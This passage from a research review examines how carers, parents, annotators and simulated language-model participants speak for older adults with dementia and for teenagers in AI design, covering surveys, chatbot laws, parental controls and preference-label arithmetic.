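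| Mechanism | What the system does | One user's experience |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability constraint | Gives cautious or limited answers and declines risky requests | When he asked about dizziness, it told him to contact a doctor |
| Human oversight embedding | Requires a relative or clinician to check or approve something | He couldn't change a reminder time without a second person's face recognition |
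| Cognitive engagement maintenance | Asks questions and gives hints before it gives an answer | It helped him think back to where he had left his medicine |
| Human–AI relationship regulation | Limits long conversations and suggests other company or activities | It stopped chatting and told him to go and do something else |
| Risk transparency and control | Shows warnings and recording notices, and offers settings that carers often manage | He held back because it told him that it was recording |

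Cognitive engagement maintenance is meant to help people think for themselves. The other four mechanisms mainly reduce risk, and oversight also transfers authority from the user to someone else. The researchers found that almost all the people with mild impairment, and many with moderate impairment, felt some conflict between these mechanisms and their independence.

The man with the dizziness trusted the system more because it hadn't guessed at a diagnosis. But he resented being referred to his family about decisions he could make himself, and said he was an adult with his own dignity. Another user complained that the accessibility features had become a barrier, because tasks she could once do alone now took many steps and other people's involvement.

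The researchers conclude that protections that help people with severe impairment can restrict those with milder impairment. They also found that carers stressed risk control and oversight, while users stressed their own judgment and dignity. That fits the claim about safety and control, but it doesn't show that a carer and a user disagree about the same person. The users who complained mostly had mild impairment, while the carers quoted in the study were speaking for people too impaired to interview, so a man who can set his own reminders and a doctor whose patient can't may both be right.

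Relatives and doctors reported almost no complaints from people with severe impairment. One carer said that the person did whatever she was told and didn't seem to mind. The analysis made complaints even harder to find, because Meng and colleagues removed or qualified carers' statements about feelings the carers couldn't observe. This was careful, but it meant that a severely impaired person's frustration could be recorded only if it showed in their behaviour and a carer reported it.

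A little direct evidence suggests that people come to welcome limits. A man with moderate impairment said that he would once have been quite angry about getting so little information, but that it was now "just right". People with more severe impairment also used the systems less often and for simpler tasks, and carers handled many of the steps, so the protections may suit them. Even so, Meng and colleagues argue that agreement among carers at this stage shouldn't count as proof that a design works. If a company surveys users while their impairment is mild and relatives once it is severe, complaints could fall even though nobody likes the product any better.

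### Persuasion and the off switch

In separate workshops, Singh and Martin-Hammond asked three older adults, aged 75 to 85, and six carers to imagine future voice assistants. Both groups wanted quick access to information and help connecting with other people. The carers' top priorities also included proactive help with care tasks and help persuading older people to accept care. Persuasion was not among the older adults' priorities.

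One carer imagined Harrison Ford telling people it was fine to wear adult diapers. Another carer, who also identified as an older adult, doubted that older people would find the subject so embarrassing. A survey about monitoring could easily miss control through persuasion, because an assistant can talk someone into something without a camera. Nine of the ten adult children in Berridge's study already thought they could persuade their mother, and an assistant could keep trying every day.

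The older adults wanted to be able to overrule the assistant. One asked for a "kill switch" in case it went too far. Another preferred a small device that couldn't see whether they were dressed, which fits with how little Berridge's mothers liked cameras. There were only three older adults, so these are anecdotes, and the carers were not describing those three people. Four of the six carers also identified as older adults, so the two groups overlap.

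The two groups agreed much more about ethics. Both worried about privacy, wrong answers and cost, and carers wanted the older person to stay involved instead of letting the assistant take over. One carer warned against making the assistant too aggressive, since there is little point in telling someone to drink a gallon of water a day when it is hard to get them to drink even eight ounces.

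## What changes when parents speak for children and teenagers about chatbots?

Many parents don't know whether or how their teenagers use chatbots. Parents also want more protection than teenagers do, although large majorities of both groups want rules for AI companies. Unlike many carers of adults, parents usually have legal authority over the person they speak for. A parent's answer can therefore become a setting, a company policy or a law without anyone asking the teenager.

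### What parents know about chatbot use

For *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and one parent of each, online in September and October 2025. Of the teenagers, 64% said they use chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager does. Another 18% of parents said no, 28% weren't sure and 4% had never heard of chatbots.

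The gap of 13 percentage points could exist even if every parent who answered "yes" or "no" was right. The totals would match if about 40% of the teenagers whose parents gave neither answer used chatbots. In that case, the problem is mostly parents who know they are unsure, and a design team can set their answers aside. But some parents could also have wrongly but confidently answered "yes" and others "no", with their mistakes cancelling out in the totals.

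In spring 2026, the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit, surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children aged 10 to 17 in the US and Australia. While 38% of children said they had used generative AI in the past week, only 27% of parents said their child had (FOSI, 2026). Parents also underestimated how many children do schoolwork online, which children have little reason to hide, so teenagers hiding what they do may contribute to the gap but probably isn't the main reason for it.

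Parents may also be wrong about what teenagers use AI for. Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues (2026), in *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU*, surveyed 557 parents and 539 teenagers in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain for the American nonprofit Common Sense Media.

| Use of AI | Parents who think teenagers use it for this | Teenagers who say they do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 39% | 56% |
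| Creating images or videos | 47% | 27% |
| Personal advice | 33% | 18% |
| Companionship | 20% | 5% |

Della Volpe and colleagues compare the share of parents who said teenagers use AI for a given purpose with the share of teenagers who reported that use. These shares measure different things, so they don't support the conclusion that parents overestimate emotional uses, or that their estimate for companionship is four times too high. Parents were describing teenagers in general, not guessing a percentage or describing their own child. If 5% of teenagers use AI for companionship, a parent who says teenagers use it for companionship is right about some of them. The order of the uses is better evidence of a mistake. More parents named image and video creation than information search, but twice as many teenagers reported searching for information as creating images and video.

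The share of teenagers who use AI for company also depends heavily on how researchers ask. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* describes a US survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. In the Pew survey, 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. A parent's guess of 20% would be far too low by the first survey's measure and too high by either of Pew's.

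When parents talk about their own child, they seem more likely to underestimate emotional use of chatbots. For *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (2024), Yu, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 13 parents and seven teenagers in early 2024. Most of the parents thought their children had never used generative AI or had used only ChatGPT. Three of the teenagers had used Character.ai, where people talk to chatbots that play characters.

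Yu and colleagues also analysed 181 Reddit posts and comments that appeared to be by teenagers. The most often mentioned use was emotional support, and some teenagers described a chatbot as a therapist or a friend who doesn't judge. Reddit posts can't show how common this use is, because someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot has more reason to post than someone who used it for homework.

*Parents’ Perceptions About the Use of Generative AI Systems by Adolescents* (Eira, Rasouli and Charisi, 2025), a study from the UN crime research institute UNICRI, surveyed 159 parents in 19 countries. When asked about personal or sensitive uses, almost half said their teenager never used AI that way, and almost a third didn't know. Parents may know from the news that teenagers confide in chatbots but not suspect that their own child does. A company that wants to know how teenagers use its chatbot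 should ask them or check its own records.

### What parents would allow

The Pew survey asked teenagers what they had done with chatbots, but it asked parents what they would be OK with. A parent can know what a teenager does with a chatbot and still object to it. Most of the parents not included in the table were unsure.

| Use of chatbots | Teenagers who have done it | Parents OK with it | Parents not OK with it |
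|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 57% | 79% | 6% |
| Help with schoolwork | 54% | 58% | 23% |
| Fun or entertainment | 47% | 69% | 11% |
| Casual conversation | 16% | 28% | 45% |
| Emotional support or advice | 12% | 18% | 58% |

Emotional support is the only use that most parents reject, and few teenagers report it. But the table doesn't establish that their values differ, because parents said which uses they accept and teenagers said which they have tried. A teenager who has never confided in a chatbot may still want to be able to, and one who has may regret it.

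The totals also don't show how many families are in conflict. Anywhere from none to all of the 12% of teenagers who have sought emotional support from chatbots could have parents who accept it. Pew surveyed parents and teenagers in pairs, so researchers could use its data to count the families in conflict.

Parents' views on chatbots and teenagers' use of them both differ by race. Among Black families, 27% of parents find emotional support from a chatbot acceptable, and 21% of teenagers have used one for it. Among White families, the figures are 17% and 8%. A default setting based on the average parent would fit some communities worse than others.

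Parents' answers also depend on how the question is worded. In Pew's survey, 58% of American parents were OK with chatbots helping with schoolwork. In a separate American survey reported by Common Sense Media (2026), most parents considered AI in school assignments unacceptable and thought it should have consequences. "Help" may have made parents think of tutoring, while "using AI in school assignments" sounds like cheating. Most of the children and teenagers in the second survey thought using AI in assignments was innovative and should be encouraged.

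Parents' own experience with AI predicts their answers. Almost half of the parents in the UNICRI survey agreed that AI chatbots should be restricted for teenagers until proper regulation is in place. Parents who used AI at least weekly were more likely to disagree, and were also more positive about its effects on critical thinking and schoolwork. They may have learned that chatbots are less dangerous than they feared, or they may use AI because they already liked it. Either way, a company that recruits parents from among its own customers will probably hear less support for restrictions than one that recruits at a school gate. Eira and colleagues recruited through social media, so their sample may include too many parents who are comfortable with technology.

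### Different worries

Teenagers also worry about AI, but sometimes about different things than parents do. The parents in Yu's interviews were mainly concerned about sexual or violent content, data collection and misinformation, and nearly all feared that children would stop thinking for themselves. The teenagers were more worried about becoming dependent on virtual relationships and about what other teenagers might do with AI. One described a friend who used a bot to flood a group chat with spiders to target somebody who hated them. On Reddit, teenagers were upset that others had made chatbots of them without asking.

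A chatbot designed around these parents' worries would filter content and limit data collection, but might do nothing to help a teenager who can't stop talking to it. The parents were trying to protect their children but would have missed a danger the children saw, which doesn't fit the claim that proxies simply put more weight on safety than primary users do. Twenty interviews are weak evidence about families in general, but parents who have never seen a character chatbot are unlikely to ask for protection from one.

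Larger surveys also show that teenagers see the risks. In the four European countries, 62% of teenagers said AI will make kids less creative, and 54% worried about becoming so dependent on it that they would struggle to function without it as adults. In the Pew survey, 36% expected AI to affect their own lives positively over the next 20 years, and 15% negatively. They were less hopeful about society, with 31% expecting a positive effect and 26% a negative one.

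Parents worry more than teenagers, but how much more depends on the country. Della Volpe and colleagues asked both groups about six possible harms, including impersonation and biased information. Averaged across the six harms, 88% of parents and 77% of teenagers in Poland were concerned. Dutch parents were as concerned as Polish parents, but Dutch teenagers were 29 percentage points below Dutch parents. A correction based on Dutch families would therefore be far too large for Polish ones.

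### Where they agree

Majorities of both parents and teenagers support rules for AI companies. In the American survey that asked about schoolwork, three in four parents and the same share of children backed government oversight of AI. The European survey asked both groups about the same policies, so it comes closest of these surveys to directly testing the claim about safety and control.

| Policy | Parents in favour | Teenagers in favour |
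|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | 88% | 81% |
| Holding companies accountable for serious harm | 85% | 78% |
| Safety testing before release to teenagers | 84–88% | 73% |
| Age verification | 84–88% | 68% |

The ranges are there because Della Volpe and colleagues' text gives only the lowest and highest figures for parents across the four policies. Each group's results have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin for a difference between the groups is about 6. The 7-point gaps for labelling and accountability are only slightly larger than that. The gap is at least 16 points for age verification, the policy that would most directly limit what teenagers can do.

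This is modest evidence for the claim, since parents favour every policy more than teenagers do and the gap is widest where the policy restricts teenagers. But a survey of parents would still have correctly predicted what most teenagers want, even on age verification. Support for age verification may be lower among American adults. In Common Sense Media's *Adults Overwhelmingly Believe Children Need Age-Based Online Protections* (2026), a little over half supported it for AI, though they were answering a different question in a different country.

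Common Sense Media campaigns for laws to protect children from AI, and its choice of questions may reflect that. Agreeing that companies should test their products is also much easier than agreeing on who may read a teenager's conversations.

### Do parental controls work?

In families that use parental controls, between 81% and 86% of parents and children told FOSI that the controls work, depending on the control. But a child can agree that a filter blocks what it is meant to block and still resent it. The figure also leaves out families that gave up on controls after an argument. Disney and TikTok, a FOSI member, paid for the research, and technology companies may well prefer parental controls to bans.

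Earlier research on the internet and social media is less encouraging. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which children strongly disliked very restrictive or invasive controls, which could also damage trust and communication with their parents. In a diary study by Wisniewski and colleagues, most of the online risks that teenagers reported were fairly minor, and minor risks can help teenagers learn to cope with bigger ones. These studies predate parental controls on chatbots, and a months-long attachment to a chatbot probably isn't useful practice in the way that an awkward message from a stranger may be.

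Trust affects safety because parents often rely on children to tell them about problems. Nine in ten children in FOSI's survey said they could talk to their parents if something online made them feel unsafe. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, suggests that many don't tell an adult. Of those who had used chatbots, 17% said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of these children told a trusted adult the last time it happened. Some may have thought it too trivial to mention, and others may have feared losing access.

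Secretly monitoring children would reveal some of what they don't mention, but it would reduce their privacy. When Yu and colleagues did their interviews, chatbots had few parental controls, so some parents read their children's chat histories or had their children use the parent's account, though children could delete messages before a parent looked. One mother, a survivor of domestic violence, used an app to see and hear what was happening around her child without the child's consent, because the child sometimes stayed with her partner. An average teenager's view of surveillance is a poor guide to a case like hers.

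No study described here has compared similar teenagers with and without chatbot controls to see which group came to more harm. Until a study does, the case for these controls rests on plausible reasoning and families' opinions.

### From parents' fears to products and laws

OpenAI launched parental controls in autumn 2025, according to Axios' *AI is changing childhood. The guardrails aren't ready* (2025). The controls don't let parents read a teenager's ChatGPT conversations. YourTeenMag, a publication for parents, likes that this gives teenagers room to explore, but objects that parents may not find out that their child is struggling. It adds that teenagers can switch to another account or app. The design gives parents some control without full surveillance, a compromise that a survey of worried parents alone might not have produced.

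Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reports that Character.AI closed its chatbots to under-18s after lawsuits over the suicides of two teenagers. A ban protects teenagers from the product's harms, but it removes whatever comfort other teenagers got from it, including those on Reddit who said they had nobody else to talk to.

California's new chatbot law also began with a death. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, two lawyers at the firm ZwillGen, explain what companies have to do:

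- determine every user's age, or apply the protections for minors to everyone
- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot
- switch off persistent memory and push notifications by default for children
- submit to independent audits

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties don't start until July 1. A company that identifies and excludes minors avoids nearly all of these duties. This gives companies a reason to shut teenagers out, as Character.AI did, even though the law is supposed to make chatbots safer for them.

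Parents featured heavily in the public case for the law. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, quotes Newsom saying that parents can't compete with algorithms, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a sponsor of the bill, speaking as a parent of teenagers. OpenAI also supported the law. The United States has never ratified the UN convention that gives children a right to be heard. Lecher doesn't say whether legislators consulted any minors, whereas Pew had two teenagers review its questionnaire.

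The result may be compatible with what teenagers want. Switching off memory and notifications, along with the time limits that Lecher describes, addresses dependency, which worried the teenagers in Yu's study more than it worried their parents. But teenagers' support for oversight in general doesn't show whether they want a chatbot to keep no memory of past conversations, so they would have to be asked about that directly.

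The law's rule for emergencies shows that safety and parental control can be separated. Lecher writes that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But Eichen and Leong write that when a threat is credible and imminent, the company must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The second option protects the child without telling the parents.

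New York has focused on how chatbots behave. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on October 28, 2026 that bans companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with anyone under 18. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), a chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions, flatter a child or encourage secrecy. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, says that several of its categories are broadly worded or undefined, so it is hard to tell where ordinary responsiveness becomes illegal. For example, praising a child's good essay might count as flattery.

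Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion bot laws by September 2026. Three were already in force, including earlier ones in California and New York, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

Some critics of strict rules would give parents more power. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* for better parental controls and targeted safeguards instead of age verification and blanket bans. Parents who set their own rules can allow more than a law would, but a teenager with strict parents could have less freedom than under a uniform rule.

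### The case for parental authority

Children can't always judge how a chatbot affects them. In Common Sense Media's survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, only 35% knew that AI can't tell true statements from false ones. Among daily AI users, 42% said that giving it up for a month would be hard. A quarter of those who had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI said it sometimes understands them better than most people do. Children who use AI more are also lonelier, but loneliness may lead to AI use rather than result from it.

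Children also accept that parents have a role. In FOSI's survey, 92% of children and 91% of parents said that parents are responsible for teaching children about online safety. The children's answer doesn't mean that they agree to any particular restriction.

The strongest argument concerns rare and severe harms. Suppose a chatbot feature seriously harms one teenager in 10,000. The chance that a survey of 1,458 teenagers would include at least one of them is

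1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1458 ≈ 0.14

The feature could be too dangerous to release even if nearly every teenager in the survey honestly said it was fine. The survey also can't include teenagers who have died. So it is reasonable for a parent or a legislature to overrule what most teenagers say they want when there is good evidence of this kind of harm.

But asking the parents of the same 1,458 teenagers wouldn't reveal the harm either. Evidence of harm has to come from incident reports, company records and court cases, such as the October 2026 lawsuit in which eight states accused OpenAI of hurting children. That evidence can justify a restriction whether or not parents favour it, but it doesn't make parents better informed about what their own teenager does or wants. In the UNICRI survey, 43% of parents said they didn't know enough about using AI responsibly to guide their child.

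Parental alerts are the hardest case. A parent who learns that a child is planning suicide may be able to save the child's life, and the census suggests that many children won't speak up. But some teenagers turn to a chatbot because there is something they can't tell their parents. Yu's Reddit sample included 24 posts and comments from a forum for bisexual teenagers. An alert that reveals a teenager's sexuality could put them at risk in some homes, and parents who don't know their child's sexuality won't mention that risk in a survey. Limiting alerts to credible and imminent threats would reduce this danger while keeping most of the benefit.

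A parent's authority should also depend on the child's age. According to CHC's summary of the US survey on AI companions, younger teenagers trust these companions significantly more than older teenagers do, which makes supervision more useful at 13 than at 17. From January 1, 2027, California's Digital Age Assurance Act will require app developers to request a signal showing whether a user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. Companies could use this signal to give 17-year-olds more privacy from their parents than 12-year-olds get.

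## How does proxy input enter AI design and training?

Even AI projects that aim to involve the people they affect sometimes ask someone else instead. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues analysed 80 papers on participatory AI, in which researchers involve affected people in designing a system, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. All 80 projects let participants help shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, for example by choosing what it optimizes or how certain it must be before it acts. A mother who joined a typical project could help design the alert sent to her daughter but would have no say in what triggers it.

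Project leaders picked the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and only 18 projects involved the same people more than once.

### Stand-ins, go-betweens and models

Delgado and colleagues use "proxy" for anyone or anything that takes the place of direct contact with the people affected. In one project, educators played children to help design how a robot should behave. Another project, on a health counselling chatbot, used actors trained to play patients to explore what caregivers might need. An interviewee at a company recruited colleagues from the same background as the intended users, but admitted that tech employees may be "strange in different ways".

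In other projects, design researchers talked to the participants and passed on what they had learned to the people building the algorithm, one of whom "hardly got to talk to them at all". A daughter's guess about her mother could therefore reach the engineers as a researcher's summary.

Some teams trained models on people's choices and let the models vote for them. One interviewee had worked on a system for allocating resources, where nobody could vote a hundred times a day and volunteers had only a minute or so for each decision. People spoke for themselves during training, but the model kept only what they said then. The interviewee compared modelling their values to "trying to hit a moving target", because many people's priorities changed during the process. For example, someone might start by wanting resources nearby and then wonder whether poorer areas should come first.

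Most of the reasons for using proxies are practical. Interviewees mentioned short deadlines, small budgets and participants' other commitments, and some doubted that ordinary people could follow the technical choices. One who worked on social welfare pointed out that children are stakeholders but can't legally make decisions. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) lists social workers, affected parents and government officials, but not children, as the people whom child welfare projects often involve.

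Illness can also make direct contact difficult. Jayaraman, Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues (2024) recruited nine people with cancer over a year for *What a healthcare worker wants, what a disabled person needs*, a study of technology in emergency departments, but only two could take part. The study's nine healthcare workers designed robots that would check on patients' pain. Both patients were happy with how staff had managed their pain and wanted technology for other things, such as delivering supplies. Evidence from two patients is only anecdotal, but it shows that a proxy can misjudge what someone needs without being overprotective.

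Delgado and colleagues warn that stand-ins may not be able to speak for others in the same role, let alone for people in a different one. They add that go-betweens can amplify some voices and leave out others, and that models of people's preferences become outdated. They also reject some interviewees' argument that any participation is better than none, because a token consultation can replace a real one. That seems right if the team consults only the stand-in, but a teacher's guess does little harm if the team checks it with pupils.

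More recent work shows both the old pattern and some exceptions. In one case study in *Participatory AI* (2025), users helped design the physical and visual interfaces, but the researchers alone chose the AI methods. In another, participants rejected automation, so the team avoided building features that nobody wanted. Rejecting automation is a smaller step than ruling out AI as a solution, which none of Delgado's 80 projects had let people do.

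Some researchers now ask carers to speak for themselves. *CareMirror* (2026) is based on interviews with 14 dementia carers about technology for their own wellbeing. *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026) reports on workshops where 24 professional carers discussed the benefits and drawbacks of an AI care system and how they would change it. This approach avoids presenting a carer's view as the user's, but changes to a care system also affect the people receiving care, who would still need to be asked.

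### How common are proxies?

Delgado and colleagues cite ten papers as examples of stand-ins, but they don't count how many of the 80 projects used proxies. Accessibility research offers better counts. Mack and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?*, reviewed 506 papers published at two leading conferences between 2010 and 2019. Of the 477 with user studies, 38 (8%) used proxies, mostly caregivers or specialists such as therapists and teachers.

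| Group the research was for | Papers | Papers using proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic people | 31 | 7 (23%) |
| People with intellectual or developmental disabilities | 14 | 3 (21%) |
| People with cognitive impairments | 46 | 8 (17%) |
| Deaf or hard-of-hearing people | 57 | 0 |

The 8% covers only papers in which people answered in place of someone else. Mack and colleagues did not count carers who took part only as carers, even though a design team can easily mistake their wishes for the user's. In most of the 38 papers, disabled people also took part. It is unclear how many papers relied on proxies alone, because one passage in the review implies six and another gives 18. Either number is under 4% of the papers with user studies. Few of the 38 papers gave a reason for using proxies.

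In research on technology for autistic children, the lack of any outside input was a bigger problem than reliance on proxies. *Agency of Autistic Children in Technology Research* (Spiel, Frauenberger and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 185 papers from 148 projects for children under ten. In about three quarters of the papers, the researchers designed the technology themselves after reading up on the subject. Only 21 projects involved anyone else in the design. Ten of these involved the children, nine family members and nine teachers, with some overlap.

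About one paper in seven described technology for recording and interpreting children's behaviour, often without the child's explicit assent. None of these projects involved outside stakeholders in the design. This complicates the claim about safety and control, because researchers designed the technology closest to surveillance without asking parents either, though parents may well have approved of it.

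Later reviews suggest the problem persists. According to *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), most of the studies it reviewed on robots for autistic people left autistic people out of the design stage, and nearly a fifth left out their perspectives altogether. In *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024), a review of AI for people with sight loss, only 16 of 85 papers reported a test with even one visually impaired person. Five more tested only with sighted people, and in one of these all 20 participants wore blindfolds.

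Mack and colleagues found a much better record, with disabled or older participants in 90% of papers. But that figure excludes papers without user studies, and both conferences specialize in how people use technology. Papers that mainly present a new algorithm seem much more likely to involve no users. None of these reviews covers commercial products.

### From "always alert me" to a default setting

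Jayaraman and colleagues also held design sessions on robots for people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. The eight professionals mostly wanted robots to help with physical care, safety and companionship, and one imagined a robot that would call the family if an older person wandered off. The five people with dementia or mild impairment wanted robots to support their independence and help them learn new things, and one said that "the machine shouldn't think for me".

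This only partly fits the claim about safety and control. The people with impairments wanted a more proactive robot than the professionals did, so they weren't simply asking to be left alone. The groups were also small, and the professionals weren't speaking for these five people.

Suppose a daughter makes a similar request to a design team: "Always alert me when my mother goes out." The table follows her request through an imaginary project.

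| Step | A record that loses the speaker | A record that keeps her |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 12 participants with experience of dementia | 10 sons and daughters, 2 people with dementia |
| Interview | "Always alert me" | Daughter, giving her own view: "Always alert me" |
| Requirement | Users need an alert sent when they go out | Daughter wants an alert when her mother goes out; mother not yet asked |
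| Default setting | Alerts on | Daughter has requested alerts; waiting for mother's answer |
| Training label | The response that sends an alert is better | A carer, giving her own view, prefers the response that sends an alert |
| Evaluation | 90% of users are satisfied | 90% of carers are satisfied; no primary users asked |

Researchers can easily record who is speaking when they recruit participants. *CareMirror* recruited through Reddit groups about dementia and accepted only current or former carers, which made sense for a study of carers' wellbeing. Its participant list shows whether each person was still a carer, how long they had been one and whom they cared for, and marks professionals with an asterisk. If a company recruited this way for a monitoring product and left out these details, its "dementia participants" would include only carers and none of the people it planned to monitor.

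Interviews and surveys can fail to record who is answering, even when the right person has signed up. Mack and colleagues describe a survey for people with motor impairments that someone else often filled in because the user was a child or had difficulty doing it. The helper may have typed the user's answers or made them up, and the data don't show which. A final question about who chose the answers would help. Meng and colleagues gave patients and carers different codes and kept the disagreements between their accounts instead of assuming that the carer was right.

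The meaning probably changes most when someone turns the interview into a requirement, and "alert me" becomes "users need an alert". The person who writes the requirement may never have met the daughter, particularly if a go-between did the interviews. Tagging her answer with her role, as the navigation study recommended, helps only if the tag stays attached when someone rewrites the answer.

Most settings menus have no place to record who wanted a setting. ElliQ, a companion robot for older people who live alone, handles this better. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a caregiver suggests a goal for the user, the robot presents it to the user and promotes it only if the user agrees. The company's code of ethics also requires the user's explicit permission before the robot shares data. The developers had discussed whether a caregiver who pays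 for the robot should have a claim on the data.

The developers started by asking what kind of AI they would trust "to live alongside our own parents". They asked this as adult children, yet their rules put the parent in control. This suggests that people who think as sons and daughters don't always design for oversight, but the evidence is weak because it comes from the company's own documents and two of the paper's seven authors work there. The user's control is also limited. Healthcare professionals can set some goals themselves once a user has connected them to the robot. A user's agreement may also mean little if her children can persuade her to give it, as most of those in Berridge's study expected to.

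A product that learns from use can also record a carer's choices as the user's. One carer told Meng and colleagues about a man with severe impairment who couldn't manage the steps himself: "We basically click for him, and he just follows." A system trained on those clicks would learn his carers' preferences and store them as his. Separate logins would fix this if people used them, but a carer in a hurry may not, so the system could also occasionally ask who is holding the device.

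Evaluation could catch all these mistakes, but not if carers also do the evaluating. A daughter who gets every alert she asked for will probably rate the product highly. The team should report carers' and users' ratings separately, and state how many users gave no rating. It could also count how often users try to switch the alerts off, since even people who can't fill in a questionnaire may do that.

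### Labellers who guess for other people

Companies also train language models on the judgments of people who have no connection to the user. A labeller sees two responses to the same message and picks the better one. Suppose an older woman tells her home assistant that she is going for a walk. One response wishes her a nice time, and the other also offers to let her daughter know. A labeller aged 30 could choose the response the woman would want, the one that seems best for her, or the one they would like themselves. Proxy interviews have the same ambiguity, but here the labeller has never met her.

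There is little direct evidence on how well labellers do this. Relatives correctly predict about 68% of treatment choices, and there is no obvious reason strangers would do better. If labellers choose for the woman instead of predicting her choice, the experiments on risky choices suggest they may also be more cautious than she would be.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) provides the best evidence that a labeller's identity may not matter much. The researchers asked people of different races to explain whether three messages were offensive, and men, women and non-binary people to put a positive slant on a text. Identity made very little difference to the answers. But the researchers didn't compare labellers by age or disability on these tasks, and deciding whether a message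 is offensive is different from deciding whether a daughter should know that her mother has gone out.

If users and labellers do want different things, training can make the problem worse. A common method gives each response a score r, chosen so that the share of labellers who prefer response A to response B is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 30% of primary users and 70% of carers prefer the response that offers an alert, and carers supply 80% of the labels. The pooled share is then

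0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The alert therefore scores higher, by ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49. With labels from users alone, it would have scored about 0.85 lower than the other response. In this example, the ranking flips once carers supply more than half the labels.

The next stage of training pushes the model toward higher-scoring responses, not toward offering an alert 62% of the time. The model may therefore end up offering one almost every time, even though 70% of users would rather it didn't. Using only users' labels would create the opposite problem for the 30% who want alerts. A model that asks each user whether they want alerts would serve both groups better. If the company has recorded each labeller's role and which question they were answering, it can at least see the disagreement and try to correct for it.

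### Language models as simulated participants

A design team can also ask a language model to play the user instead of consulting people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested this with four models, 16 identities and 3,200 human participants. They told each model to speak from the perspective of, for example, a person with impaired vision living in America. They then compared its answers with those of people who had impaired vision and those of people who didn't but were imitating someone who did. The imitators answered as a proxy does when taking the proxy-patient perspective, so the test shows whether a model's answers are closer to the person's or to a proxy's.

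When the models answered as people with impaired vision, they sounded more like the proxies. Their answers about what it is like to be such a person in American society were significantly closer to the proxies' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. On two political questions, this was true in 27 of 48. Asked about immigration, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to fully see the crowds at the border, as if blindness must shape all of a person's opinions. One likely reason is that blind people rarely mention their blindness when they write about immigration, so text that does mention it often comes from sighted people.

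The numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because the 24 comparisons aren't independent. They come from applying six measures to the same answers from four models. The group with impaired vision also included colour-blind people, whose experience of American society may be very different from a blind person's. The imitators were strangers recruited online, so the study can't show whether models resemble relatives who know the person well.

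The models also gave less varied answers than people did. In 100 responses to a question, GPT-4 usually used only three of the five answer categories. Raising the setting that controls randomness made the output incoherent before the answers became as varied as people's. This lack of variety would be a serious flaw in a study of monitoring, because a team needs to know about the minority who feel differently.

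The models tested were from 2023, and today's are far more capable. Wang and colleagues expected both problems to continue as long as developers train models to predict online text, because the problems come from the text rather than a lack of ability. That is plausible, but a newer model might have learned to recognize when a disability is irrelevant to the question. Someone would need to repeat the test to find out.

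In some studies, models have reproduced the results of research on humans, which supports the use of simulated participants. Wang and colleagues accept those results and say they reached a different conclusion partly because they chose questions on which groups differ, and looked at individual written answers instead of population averages. A simulation may therefore be good enough for a question that everyone answers in much the same way, but people probably differ more on whether to alert a daughter.

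A better defence is that, without the model, a team would often rely on a sighted designer's guess rather than interview a blind person. If the model is no worse than the designer, using it loses no accuracy. Wang and colleagues allow that simulations may be reasonable for pilot studies, where real research would cost too much, or where the questions would distress participants. Models can also help a team think of reactions it hadn't considered. For that purpose, the researchers got at least as much variety by giving models random personal details as by giving them a race, gender or disability. A team could use a list of these reactions to decide what to ask the mother, without pretending to know her answers. But a cheap simulation could also replace interviews that the team would otherwise have done.

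*Habermolt* (2026) proposes a form of simulation that leaves the person in charge. People write their own input, an AI agent represents them in group discussions when they are away, and they can check and correct what it said. The paper cites work by Jarrett and colleagues, who judge such an agent by whether the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person present. This test is sensible for group decisions, but it is a weak check on how well the agent represents an individual, because misrepresenting one person out of twenty will rarely change the outcome. The design also depends on people being able to read what their agent said and notice mistakes. If a woman with advanced dementia can't do that, her daughter will probably do the checking, and the agent will then learn from a proxy.

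## How can people who are usually spoken for be heard directly?

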